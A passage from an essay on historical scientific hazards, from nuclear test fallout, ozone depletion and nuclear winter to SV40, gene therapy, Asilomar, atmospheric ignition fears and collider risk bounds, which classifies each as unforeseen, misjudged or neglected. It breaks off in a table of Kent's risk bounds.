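Fallout from the Bravo test overexposed about 665 island residents. Anyone who stayed on Rongelap, 125 miles from the explosion, would have received about 180 roentgens. A few hundred roentgens can kill. The Americans evacuated Rongelap two days after the test. In May, Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to testing in the area, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*.

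Fallout also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, about 85 miles from the explosion. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American doctors blamed infection from his many transfusions.

Bravo's yield and fallout were both misjudged, but the fallout was also partly neglected. In 1953 Thomas Shipman, head of the health division at Los Alamos, warned that nobody could be sure fallout would miss inhabited islands. The task force planned to evacuate islanders after a test if necessary, but thought it unnecessary to evacuate them beforehand, and the US Pacific command considered doing so politically undesirable. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and a Pentagon agency, and relied on records that the task force had kept partly to protect the government from legal claims. They generally defend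 the task force, which makes their evidence of Shipman's warning more convincing.

### Starfish Prime

A nuclear explosion in space releases electrons that the Earth's magnetic field can trap. They spiral back and forth along the field lines and drift around the planet, forming a radiation belt. The United States had already made such belts on purpose in 1958, when it exploded three small bombs high above the South Atlantic in a project called Argus. Those belts were weak and lasted several weeks. Scientists also knew that a high-altitude nuclear explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio waves strong enough to drive currents through power lines.

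On 9 July 1962, in the Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (1976), a review by the Los Alamos physicist Herman Hoerlin, reports that the strength and lifetime of the resulting radiation belt were both unexpected, and that about 10 per cent of the trapped electrons were still there a year later. The electromagnetic pulse was also far larger than expected, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*.

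Earlier tests were a poor guide to the belt. The Argus bombs were hundreds of times smaller. Teak, a 1958 test in the megaton range, exploded at only 77 kilometres, and roughly one in ten million of its electrons ended up in a belt, compared with about one in twenty for Starfish Prime. Hoerlin thought the most likely reason was that jets of debris had shot across the magnetic field lines, carrying electrons to heights of 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres. Scientists had little experience of this region, since they had discovered the Earth's natural radiation belts only in 1958.

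The worst damage was to satellites. Ariel, a joint British and American satellite, was 7,400 kilometres from Johnston Island at the time of the explosion, but within four days its solar cells had deteriorated so much that it worked only intermittently. Transit 4B stopped transmitting on 2 August, and the research satellite Traac failed about a week and a half later.

Hoerlin describes damage to these three satellites, Discover counts at least six, and the American Physical Society (APS) says the test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The exact number is hard to settle because the damage built up over weeks or months and some satellites were already wearing out. Traac's solar cells, for example, had lost some of their power before the test.

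Accounts of the pulse also differ. Discover reports that it knocked out hundreds of streetlights and caused widespread telephone failures in Hawaii, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Hoerlin mentions only brief outages of one street-lighting system and some damage to electronic equipment.

Starfish Prime was a misjudged hazard because scientists had identified both the radiation belt and the electromagnetic pulse but were wrong about their size. The harm was small mainly because people had so little in orbit. Hoerlin calculated that four months after the test, an astronaut in a polar orbit would have received at least 60 rads a day even in a heavily shielded spacecraft, enough to cause radiation sickness within days. Today people rely on thousands of satellites for navigation, communications and weather forecasts, so the same mistake would do far more harm.

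### Nuclear winter

For decades after 1945, planners expected a nuclear war to kill people through blast, fire and radiation. But in 1952, before the Mike test, Air Force major Norair Lulejian and astronomer Natarajan Visvanathan studied whether dust from the explosion could reflect enough sunlight to cool the whole Earth, and found no appreciable chance of it. Kunkle and Ristvet call these studies the first description of nuclear winter. This overstates the similarity, because the studies considered dust from a test, while the later theory is about smoke from burning cities.

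In 1982, while studying what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere, Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires in forests, cities and oil fields would produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that temperatures on land would fall to between −15 and −25°C in many of their scenarios.

Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which rises and carries the soot up. If the soot gets above the clouds, rain can't wash it out, and it may stay up for years. The ground below gets colder and darker, and crops fail even in countries that no bomb has hit.

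Military planners missed this partly because they concentrated on blast, which they could calculate reliably. They often left out fire damage because it depends on the weather and on what there is to burn. Scientists had also lacked some of the relevant experience, which several of Sagan's colleagues gained by working on dust storms on Mars and on the theory that an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs. Both subjects involve how particles in the air cool a planet.

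Nuclear winter has never happened, and scientists still disagree about how bad it would be. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found a much milder effect, closer to a nuclear autumn. Alan Robock and colleagues revived the stronger view in 2007, using modern climate models in which the cooling lasted for years. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. But in 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had simulated the fires from a smaller war between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the climate much. Robock's group replied that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel.

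The main disagreements are about how much would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, and how high the soot would rise. Wildfires and volcanic eruptions provide some evidence, but nobody can test these effects directly.

Nobody foresaw the danger from smoke when physicists built the first bombs, or for 37 years afterward. This is probably the most worrying of the well-known cases. Governments had spent huge sums on nuclear weapons and employed thousands of experts to study their effects. If Xia and her colleagues are right, those experts had missed the effect that would kill the most people. However, the danger depends on a nuclear war, which everyone already had good reason to avoid.

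### Chlorofluorocarbons

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, identified CFCs as a replacement that was neither flammable nor toxic. Midgley demonstrated this to an audience of chemists by breathing in some of the gas and blowing out a candle with it. By the early 1970s James Lovelock had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, far from where anyone used them, but he wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard.

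Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the opposite conclusion in 1974. They reasoned that since nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, the gases must eventually drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms (Cl), which react with ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

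Even in this warning, Molina, Rowland and others underestimated the problem, expecting a gradual loss of ozone around the world. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. The chemists had left out reactions that convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone. These reactions occur on the surface of particles in very cold polar clouds.

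The original mistake was easy to make because Midgley's team wanted a gas that was safe in a kitchen, and CFCs were. Their stability made them safe there, but it also let them reach the ozone layer intact.

Ozone loss lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit production of CFCs, and they later agreed to end it. Ozone over Antarctica should recover to its 1980 level by about 2066, according to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment.

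Crutzen said in his 1995 Nobel lecture that people had been extremely lucky. Atom for atom, bromine is almost a hundred times as destructive to ozone as chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he argued, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

His argument is more persuasive about the chemistry than about luck. Bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, so manufacturers had good reason to prefer chlorine for a cheap gas they would make in enormous quantities. But their reasons had nothing to do with ozone, and the price of bromine is not a reliable safeguard.

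CFCs were an unforeseen hazard from 1928 until 1974. Scientists then identified the danger but misjudged it, because they did not expect the ozone hole. The danger was also partly neglected. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and other uses continued to grow.

### Polywater

In the 1960s the Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported a form of water that was thicker and denser than ordinary water and froze at a much lower temperature. They had made it by condensing water vapour inside very thin glass and quartz tubes. American researchers who examined it in 1969 concluded that its molecules had linked into long chains, and named it polywater.

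Later that year the physicist F. J. Donahoe warned in a letter to *Nature* that if polywater was more stable than ordinary water, a little of it might convert any water it touched, and if some escaped from a laboratory, it might convert the oceans. He called it the most dangerous material on Earth and wanted researchers to treat it like a deadly virus until someone proved it safe.

The hazard did not exist, because polywater's strange properties came from impurities. Other chemists found sodium, chlorine and various organic compounds in samples of polywater, and Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories showed that its infrared spectrum resembled that of his own sweat. Deryagin accepted in 1973 that impurities explained the properties.

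Researchers' samples had often been too small for a full chemical analysis, which made contamination hard to rule out. Some laboratories lost a few years of work to the episode, but Donahoe's warning did no obvious harm. The same approach could have been expensive if governments had applied it to a useful substance.

Donahoe's fear was understandable given what he believed, but there was a good reply to it even if polywater was real. Water and quartz have been in contact all over the Earth for billions of years, so if a little polywater could convert an ocean, it would probably have done so already. Donahoe was asking for proof of safety, which nobody can give for a substance they barely understand. Polywater fits none of the three grades of hazard, because the identified danger did not exist.

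### How much people foresaw

In nuclear testing, the same laboratories repeatedly miscalculated what would happen. Bravo released more than twice the expected energy. Romeo, the next test, released 11 megatons, about three times the prediction according to *The Black Hole Case*. Planners had identified the dangers of both tests and of Starfish Prime, so better data or wider safety margins might have prevented much of the harm. They had also considered more exotic disasters, including tsunamis, a colder climate and, before the first atomic test, the ignition of the atmosphere. None of these happened, but fallout, a well-known danger, harmed the people of Rongelap.

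Fission, CFCs and nuclear winter are better evidence for the argument about unforeseen hazards than the Bravo and Starfish Prime tests. In each case, competent people began work without knowing the mechanism that would make it dangerous, and the possible harm was much greater than either test could have caused. Three cases are too few to show that unforeseen hazards are usually worse than misjudged ones, but they show that some can be very serious.

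None of the cases destroyed a civilisation or killed close to 15 per cent of the world's population, which is Bostrom's threshold. They also left people time to respond. Physicists understood what fission could do years before anyone built a bomb, ozone loss took decades to build up, and nuclear winter can't happen without a war. No case involved an experiment that immediately caused a worldwide disaster, so the history of physics and chemistry offers little evidence about how likely such an experiment is.

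## Case histories from biology and medicine

Doctors can spread a hazard widely because they give some medical products to millions of healthy people. Biologists also work with organisms that can multiply on their own. In 1974, a group of biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments because they feared what such organisms might do, although nothing had yet gone wrong.

### Simian virus 40

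In the early 1950s, polio paralysed thousands of American children every year. A vaccine came into use in 1955. Manufacturers made it by growing poliovirus in kidney cells from rhesus monkeys.

In 1960 Benjamin Sweet and Maurice Hilleman found that the monkey kidney cells used to make polio vaccine often carried a virus that became known as simian virus 40 (SV40). Nobody had known of it when regulators licensed the vaccine. Researchers soon learned that it caused tumours in hamsters. A survey in 1961 and 1962 then found antibodies to the virus in many vaccinated people, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

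Manufacturers missed the virus because they could test only for contaminants they knew about, and SV40 does little visible damage to rhesus cells.

*Mesothelioma mortality in Europe* reports that between 1955 and 1963, about 90 per cent of American children, 60 per cent of American adults and 60 per cent of Europeans received vaccine that may have contained SV40. Nobody knows how many of them received live virus. When the researchers asked manufacturers for records, many did not reply, and some had apparently destroyed the information.

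Studies of cancer rates have been mostly reassuring. *Thirty-five year mortality following receipt of SV40-contaminated polio vaccine* cites a Swedish study that found no effect on cancer rates between 1960 and 1993. In 1998 Howard Strickler and colleagues found no significant increase in the suspected cancers among Americans who had probably received the contaminated vaccine.

But in the 1990s several laboratories reported SV40 in human tumours, including mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos usually causes. *Malignant mesothelioma tumours*, a recent review, cites detection rates of up to 60 per cent in mesotheliomas, but finds no conclusive evidence that the vaccine caused any of them. Researchers have also found the virus in people who never had the vaccine. Antibody surveys are hard to interpret because two common human viruses trigger similar antibodies.

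A large increase in cancer would probably have shown up by now, but a small one might not have, partly because so many people had the vaccine that there were few others to compare them with.

SV40 was an unforeseen hazard until 1960. After that, officials and manufacturers knew of the virus but allowed suspect vaccine to stay in use for up to three more years. Withdrawing it at once would have left some children unprotected against polio, a much more certain danger.

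Manufacturers eventually switched to kidney cells from African green monkeys, which were free of SV40. More than twenty years later, researchers discovered that these cells carried a monkey relative of HIV. Manufacturers could not have tested for it when they switched, because nobody had discovered that kind of virus yet. *A cautionary tale of virus and disease* calls it lucky that this strain does not infect people.

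### The mousepox experiment

Mice periodically overrun Australian farms. In the late 1990s Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues tried to develop a contagious virus that would make mice infertile. They used mousepox, which does not cause disease in people. One of their altered viruses unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice, and they published the result in 2001.

Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all the century's wars combined, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox, but some people feared that a terrorist could use the Australian method to make a form of the virus that the vaccine would not stop.

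The researchers and the Australian government had to decide whether publication was wise. The government concluded that publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

The argument for publishing is a good one where accidents are concerned, since people can avoid a danger once they have heard of it, but publication also informs any terrorist who wants such a virus, which makes the argument a poor one against that threat. The decision whether to publish depended on how many laboratories were likely to repeat the mistake and how many people had both the skill and the desire to misuse the result, but nobody had reliable figures for either.

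The experiment hurt nobody, and no misuse is known. It helped persuade officials to draw up lists of experiments that need special review.

Jackson's team had not expected the altered virus to be so deadly, but later in 2001 two other virologists in Canberra, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that earlier research had made the result predictable. They may have been right, but if nobody had predicted it when the work began, the hazard was unforeseen, even if a well-read expert could have foreseen it.

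### Leukaemia after gene therapy

Children with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency have a faulty gene that leaves them almost without an immune system, and most die in infancy without treatment. A bone marrow transplant from a well-matched donor usually works, but many children have no such donor. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and then London instead took cells from affected children's own bone marrow, used a disabled mouse virus to insert a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells.

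*Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* reports that doctors followed the first five children treated in Paris for 30 months and the first four in London for 29 months without seeing any serious side effects. In late 2002 and early 2003, two of the French children developed leukaemia, and the French authorities immediately suspended the trials.

Six children, five from the Paris trial and one from the London trial, developed leukaemia between 2 and 14 years after treatment. One of them died, and the others responded well to chemotherapy. *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches* gives the overall survival as 18 out of 20. Reviews differ slightly on the number of patients. *Gene therapy for PIDs* counts nine in Paris and ten in London, while *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy* counts eleven in France.

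To find the cause, researchers looked at where the virus had inserted itself in the leukaemic cells. In four of the children, it was in or beside the same gene, LMO2, and had switched it on, as *LMO2 at 25 years* describes. LMO2 was already known to cause leukaemia when active in the wrong cells, so this was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The insertions did not fully explain the leukaemia, however, because children with a different immune deficiency had similar insertions after gene therapy but did not develop the disease. Researchers suspected that the replacement gene was also contributing to the leukaemia in the Paris and London patients. Experiments in mice gave this idea some support, but studies of the patients' cells did not.

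The leukaemias were a misjudged hazard. *Murine Leukemias with Retroviral Insertions at Lmo2* notes that scientists had widely discussed whether this kind of treatment could cause cancer, but no case had been reported before these trials.

The harm was limited because the doctors treated only about twenty children, monitored them for years, and used a virus that could not spread to anyone else. Despite the leukaemias, 18 of the 20 children survived, which is a good result for a disease that is usually fatal.

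But the small early trials gave no early warning. If the true risk was 6 in 20, the chance that none of the first five children would ever develop leukaemia was about one in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The delay before leukaemia appeared was a bigger problem. If regulators had approved such a treatment for a common illness after 30 months without side effects, thousands of people might have received it before the danger became clear.

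### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. They hoped to use it to study genes and eventually to make drugs such as insulin.

The first alarm was over SV40, a tumour virus. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine SV40 DNA with bacterial genes and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, a virologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might carry the virus into people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step.

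By 1973 the technique was much easier, and biologists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 it asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would combine DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed this moratorium, although many scientists doubted that it was necessary.

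In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the research should resume with safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, gave "ignorance" as the reason for caution. They proposed to match the safeguards to the estimated risk, to be stricter at first, and to change the rules as people learned more. There were four levels:

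| Level of risk | Type of experiment | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and very small | Ordinary good practice, such as lab coats and no eating |
| Low | New organisms that seem no more harmful than the originals | Restricted access and safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Some probability of significant disease or ecological damage | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, and weakened organisms |
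| High | Possible severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all waste, and thoroughly tested weakened organisms |

The rules considered how much scientists knew as well as how dangerous an experiment seemed. For example, random pieces of mammal DNA required moderate containment because they might include unknown viruses. Once scientists had identified a piece and judged it harmless, they could work with it under low containment.

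The weakened organisms were bacteria and viruses altered so that they could barely survive outside a laboratory. This kind of precaution does not require researchers to predict how harm might occur, because a bacterium that dies outside the laboratory is unlikely to cause an epidemic or a harm that nobody has thought of.

Berg and his colleagues also wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments, including work with genes from the most dangerous germs. Only four or five people voted against the provisional statement, but they included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a moratorium. The next day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines in 1976.

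The feared harms did not appear. By 1977 scientists had largely dismissed the idea that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, might turn into a dangerous gut infection. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it relaxed them again for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

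In 2004, Berg wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without incident, and that the people who had said there was no risk were right. He knew of no documented harm to public health. The children who developed leukaemia had received recombinant DNA, so the technique had harmed some patients, but it had not caused the epidemics that people feared.

Recombinant DNA was therefore a misjudged hazard, but unlike the fallout from Bravo it was one that scientists had overestimated.

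### Was the caution a mistake?

Watson soon came to regard the moratorium as an overreaction, and Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, quotes him calling it "a silly emotional response". He had a reasonable point, since the scientists had no evidence of harm and no way to measure the risk.

Some of the molecular biologists' ignorance was also avoidable. Many had little training in handling dangerous germs. When the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked members of one Asilomar panel how many had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they admitted that they had too little. Anderson and a colleague already had experimental evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria.

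Strict rules also made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. Fredrickson later complained in a memoir that the restrictions had hampered research into the actual risks. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the Asilomar statement, asked how anyone could learn the truth without experimenting and taking at least a small risk.

Defenders of Asilomar reply that the caution did little to delay research. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that it set the research back by two or three years at most. He thinks the caution was prudent given what people knew at the time, but he criticises the 1976 guidelines for lacking a clear revision procedure, which delayed sensible changes unnecessarily.

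Fredrickson argued in 1991 that nobody should judge the conference by the later absence of harm or the later benefits of the research. This is fair to the participants, who could not have foreseen either. But it is less useful to someone deciding how to treat the next new technology, who needs to know how often such fears come true, and those about recombinant DNA did not.

The containment rules are much easier to justify than the moratorium, because containment lets scientists keep working and learn from the results, while a ban produces little information. The burden on research was small largely because the rules changed. If the 1976 guidelines had stayed in force for another twenty years, Watson's view would be far more convincing.

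Several new assessments appeared in 2025, the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that the fears appear to have been greatly overstated, but still call the result a remarkable success because research went ahead and led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules in the Boston area made it easier for the biotechnology industry to operate there.

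According to a less favourable retrospective, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, the conference encouraged scientists to govern themselves, and this eventually bred public distrust. Berg, by contrast, thought scientists had gained the public's trust by raising the danger themselves. Both views may be partly true, because people could admire what the scientists did in 1975 and later resent having had no say.

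The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that biological weapons were not on the Asilomar agenda because a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them. The Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Berg defended the narrow agenda by saying that a three-day meeting had to deal with the most immediate question and that misuse was still far off. He was wrong about misuse, given the Soviet programme, though an open discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped that programme.

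Cobb was describing an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, where some 300 people discussed newer worries, including mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. One participant offered to drink a mixture containing his synthetic microbe to show it was safe. A scientist at the 1975 meeting had said he had already swallowed his own microbe. Neither demonstration would reveal a slow or rare effect, just as Midgley could not learn how CFC affected the ozone layer by inhaling it.

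### Why biology differs from physics

Before the 1975 conference, the biologist Sydney Brenner warned that in his field, unlike driving, "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious". The harm from most physical accidents is limited by the energy or material people put in. Bravo's fallout did not produce more fallout, and the radiation belt from Starfish Prime gradually faded. CFCs did worldwide damage only because industry made them in enormous quantities.

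A tiny release of a living organism can cause a large outbreak because the organism reproduces. If one person caught a new virus, everyone who caught it infected two others, and nobody was immune, there would be about 8.6 billion infections after 32 rounds, more than the population of the world. Whether the laboratory had released a thimbleful or a single particle would make little difference. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the size of the original experiment does not limit them.

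None of the cases described here involved an organism that escaped from an experiment and spread around the world, and most laboratory organisms could not do so. The K-12 strain of *E. coli* has lived in laboratories since the 1920s and competes badly elsewhere, and the virus in the gene therapy trials could not reproduce. The closest example is probably the influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 after twenty years, though influenza was already a well-known danger. Many virologists think the strain came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

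A contagious organism is much more dangerous if there is a long delay between infection and illness. Doctors could stop the gene therapy trials after two cases of leukaemia because the treatment stayed in the children who received it. If a contagious virus took as long to cause illness as the gene therapy did, it might infect most of the world before anyone noticed. HIV, which came from nature, has a similar delay but has spread on a smaller scale. People typically carry it for about ten years before they become seriously ill, and it had been spreading for decades when doctors first described AIDS in 1981. By then, manufacturers were growing polio vaccine in cells that carried a relative of HIV that nobody had yet found.

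## Safety calculations for physics experiments

Physicists have several times tried to show before running an experiment that it could not destroy the world. Their calculations all concern dangers that somebody had already identified, but they are also relevant to unforeseen hazards because they show how much reassurance careful analysis can give about conditions that nobody has tested.

### Igniting the atmosphere

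Early in the work on the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might set fire to the air. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, his calculations suggested that the heat could start runaway nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Air is nearly four-fifths nitrogen, and if the nitrogen's fusion heated the surrounding air enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world.

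Teller asked Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division of the bomb project, whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe and others found good reasons to think it couldn't. The idea survived partly as a joke. At the first test, in July 1945, the flash lasted longer than the science administrator James Conant expected, and he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

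Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the reasoning in August 1946, a year after the test. They asked whether a patch of very hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. If it always lost energy faster, it would cool and the reaction would die out.

The three physicists deliberately overestimated the energy gains. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that any two that touched would react. They also used a high figure for the energy each reaction released, 17.7 million electronvolts (a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles). Most of the energy loss occurs when fast nuclei produced by fusion pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists found that the losses were greater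 than the gains at every temperature, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* in Physics Today.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) calls the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the hot air cools. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a calculated minimum of only about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees.

No bomb could have produced the conditions in which the safety margin was only 1.6. It would have had to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, because the particles from fusion travel roughly that far before giving up their energy. Heating that much air to 100 billion degrees would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, while the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In such a large region, many X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their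 way out and carry off still more energy. This energy loss would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were still guarded. They mentioned a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller later sounded more certain. Time's *The Work of Many Men* quotes him as saying that Konopinski "did prove" that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere or the ocean.

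In 1946, before an underwater bomb test, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that even the best human mind lacks the imagination to foresee what might happen when people push far into new territory. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and he was wrong to fear for the oceans. But a calculation about nitrogen does not address his general point, which is close to the modern argument about unforeseen hazards.

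Bethe gave a different reason for reassurance in a 1946 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. He noted that the centre of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, is much hotter than the material around an exploding atomic bomb. Nuclear reactions around the bomb should therefore be rarer than in stars, which burn slowly. This is an early example of a natural precedent argument, in which an experiment is judged safe because the same process has already occurred many times in nature without disaster.

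In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, would have stopped the work if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) could not see how any calculation had produced this figure, since Konopinski and his colleagues gave no probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

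Later work supports Bethe. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. They found that nitrogen fusion could never sustain itself in the air. The oceans could ignite if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a 20-million-megaton bomb exploded. The largest bomb ever exploded was about 50 megatons.

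In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, the physicist Michael Wiescher agrees that air is too thin to ignite, but says that the wartime physicists overlooked the long-lived radioactive carbon produced when neutrons from a nuclear explosion react with nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered neutrons striking nitrogen only as a possible source of heat, so their calculation was right about the fire but could not have revealed the carbon.

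### Three fears about colliders

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and smashes them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State began running in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, in 2008. People have mainly feared three disasters, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe:

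- **Strangelets.** These are small lumps of strange matter, the hypothetical material in Bostrom's example of a planet-destroying experiment. A negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole Earth.
- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space might not be in its state of lowest energy, much as a ball can rest in a hollow halfway down a hill. A violent enough collision might knock a tiny region into the lower state. That region would then expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
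- **Black holes.** If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances than physicists normally assume, and a collision might make a microscopic black hole. Most physicists expect it to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this when the LHC started. If it did not evaporate, it might slowly swallow the Earth.

All three disasters would need unusual physics. Kent lists five conditions for a strangelet disaster: stable strange matter exists, negatively charged lumps of it can last for a while, the collider makes one, it survives being slowed down by surrounding matter, and it then starts a runaway reaction. He says physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing, but he thinks the last two would be plausible if those arguments were wrong.

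### Cosmic rays as a natural precedent

Physicists did not want to rely only on theory, since the colliders were built to test theory. They looked for cases where nature had already done the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them far more energetic than anything in a collider. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them to argue against the danger of vacuum decay, and other physicists later applied the same reasoning to strangelets and black holes. It goes like this:

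1. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon, the stars and each other for billions of years. Physicists estimate how many of these collisions, N, resembled the collisions in the machine.
2. If each one had a probability p of starting a disaster, the expected number of disasters is N × p, and the chance of having had none is about e^(−Np).
3. The Moon and stars are still there, so N × p is probably not much more than 1, and p is probably not much more than 1/N.
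4. If the collider will produce n collisions of this kind, its total risk is at most about n/N.

The cosmic-ray argument is simplest for vacuum decay, because a bubble of altered space would spread from wherever it started. Hut and Rees found that a collider was much less likely to start such a bubble than cosmic rays were to have already started one close enough to reach us. Observer selection weakens this argument, because nobody would be alive to notice if a bubble had reached us.

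The danger from strangelets is harder to rule out. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it makes keeps moving very fast and may break up before it can do harm. The two beams in a collider meet head-on, so strangelets made there can be almost still. The Moon's survival might therefore be weak evidence that a collider is safe, depending on how strangelets behave.

In 1999 two groups published assessments of this danger at RHIC. The Brookhaven panel, led by Wit Busza, argued from the survival of the Moon, using several different assumptions about how strangelets form. A group at CERN, led by Alvaro de Rújula, tried to avoid the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. As Ord and his colleagues describe it, some strangelets from these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them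 in explosions that astronomers could see. From the number of exploding stars, the CERN group calculated that the risk from RHIC was less than 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years.

### Kent's criticisms

Kent first points out that "less than 2 in 100 million" is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The risk could be zero, as current theory implies, or just under 2 in 100 million, and the evidence from exploding stars is consistent with both. Kent therefore thinks that anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk really were that high.

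Kent then multiplies the risk by the number of people it threatens. The world had about six billion people at the time, so a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Almost certainly nobody would die, but over a very large number of such gambles, the average would be 120 deaths per gamble. He argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, and that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

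On other assumptions the bounds were much weaker, as Kent shows:

| Assessment | Upper bound on risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
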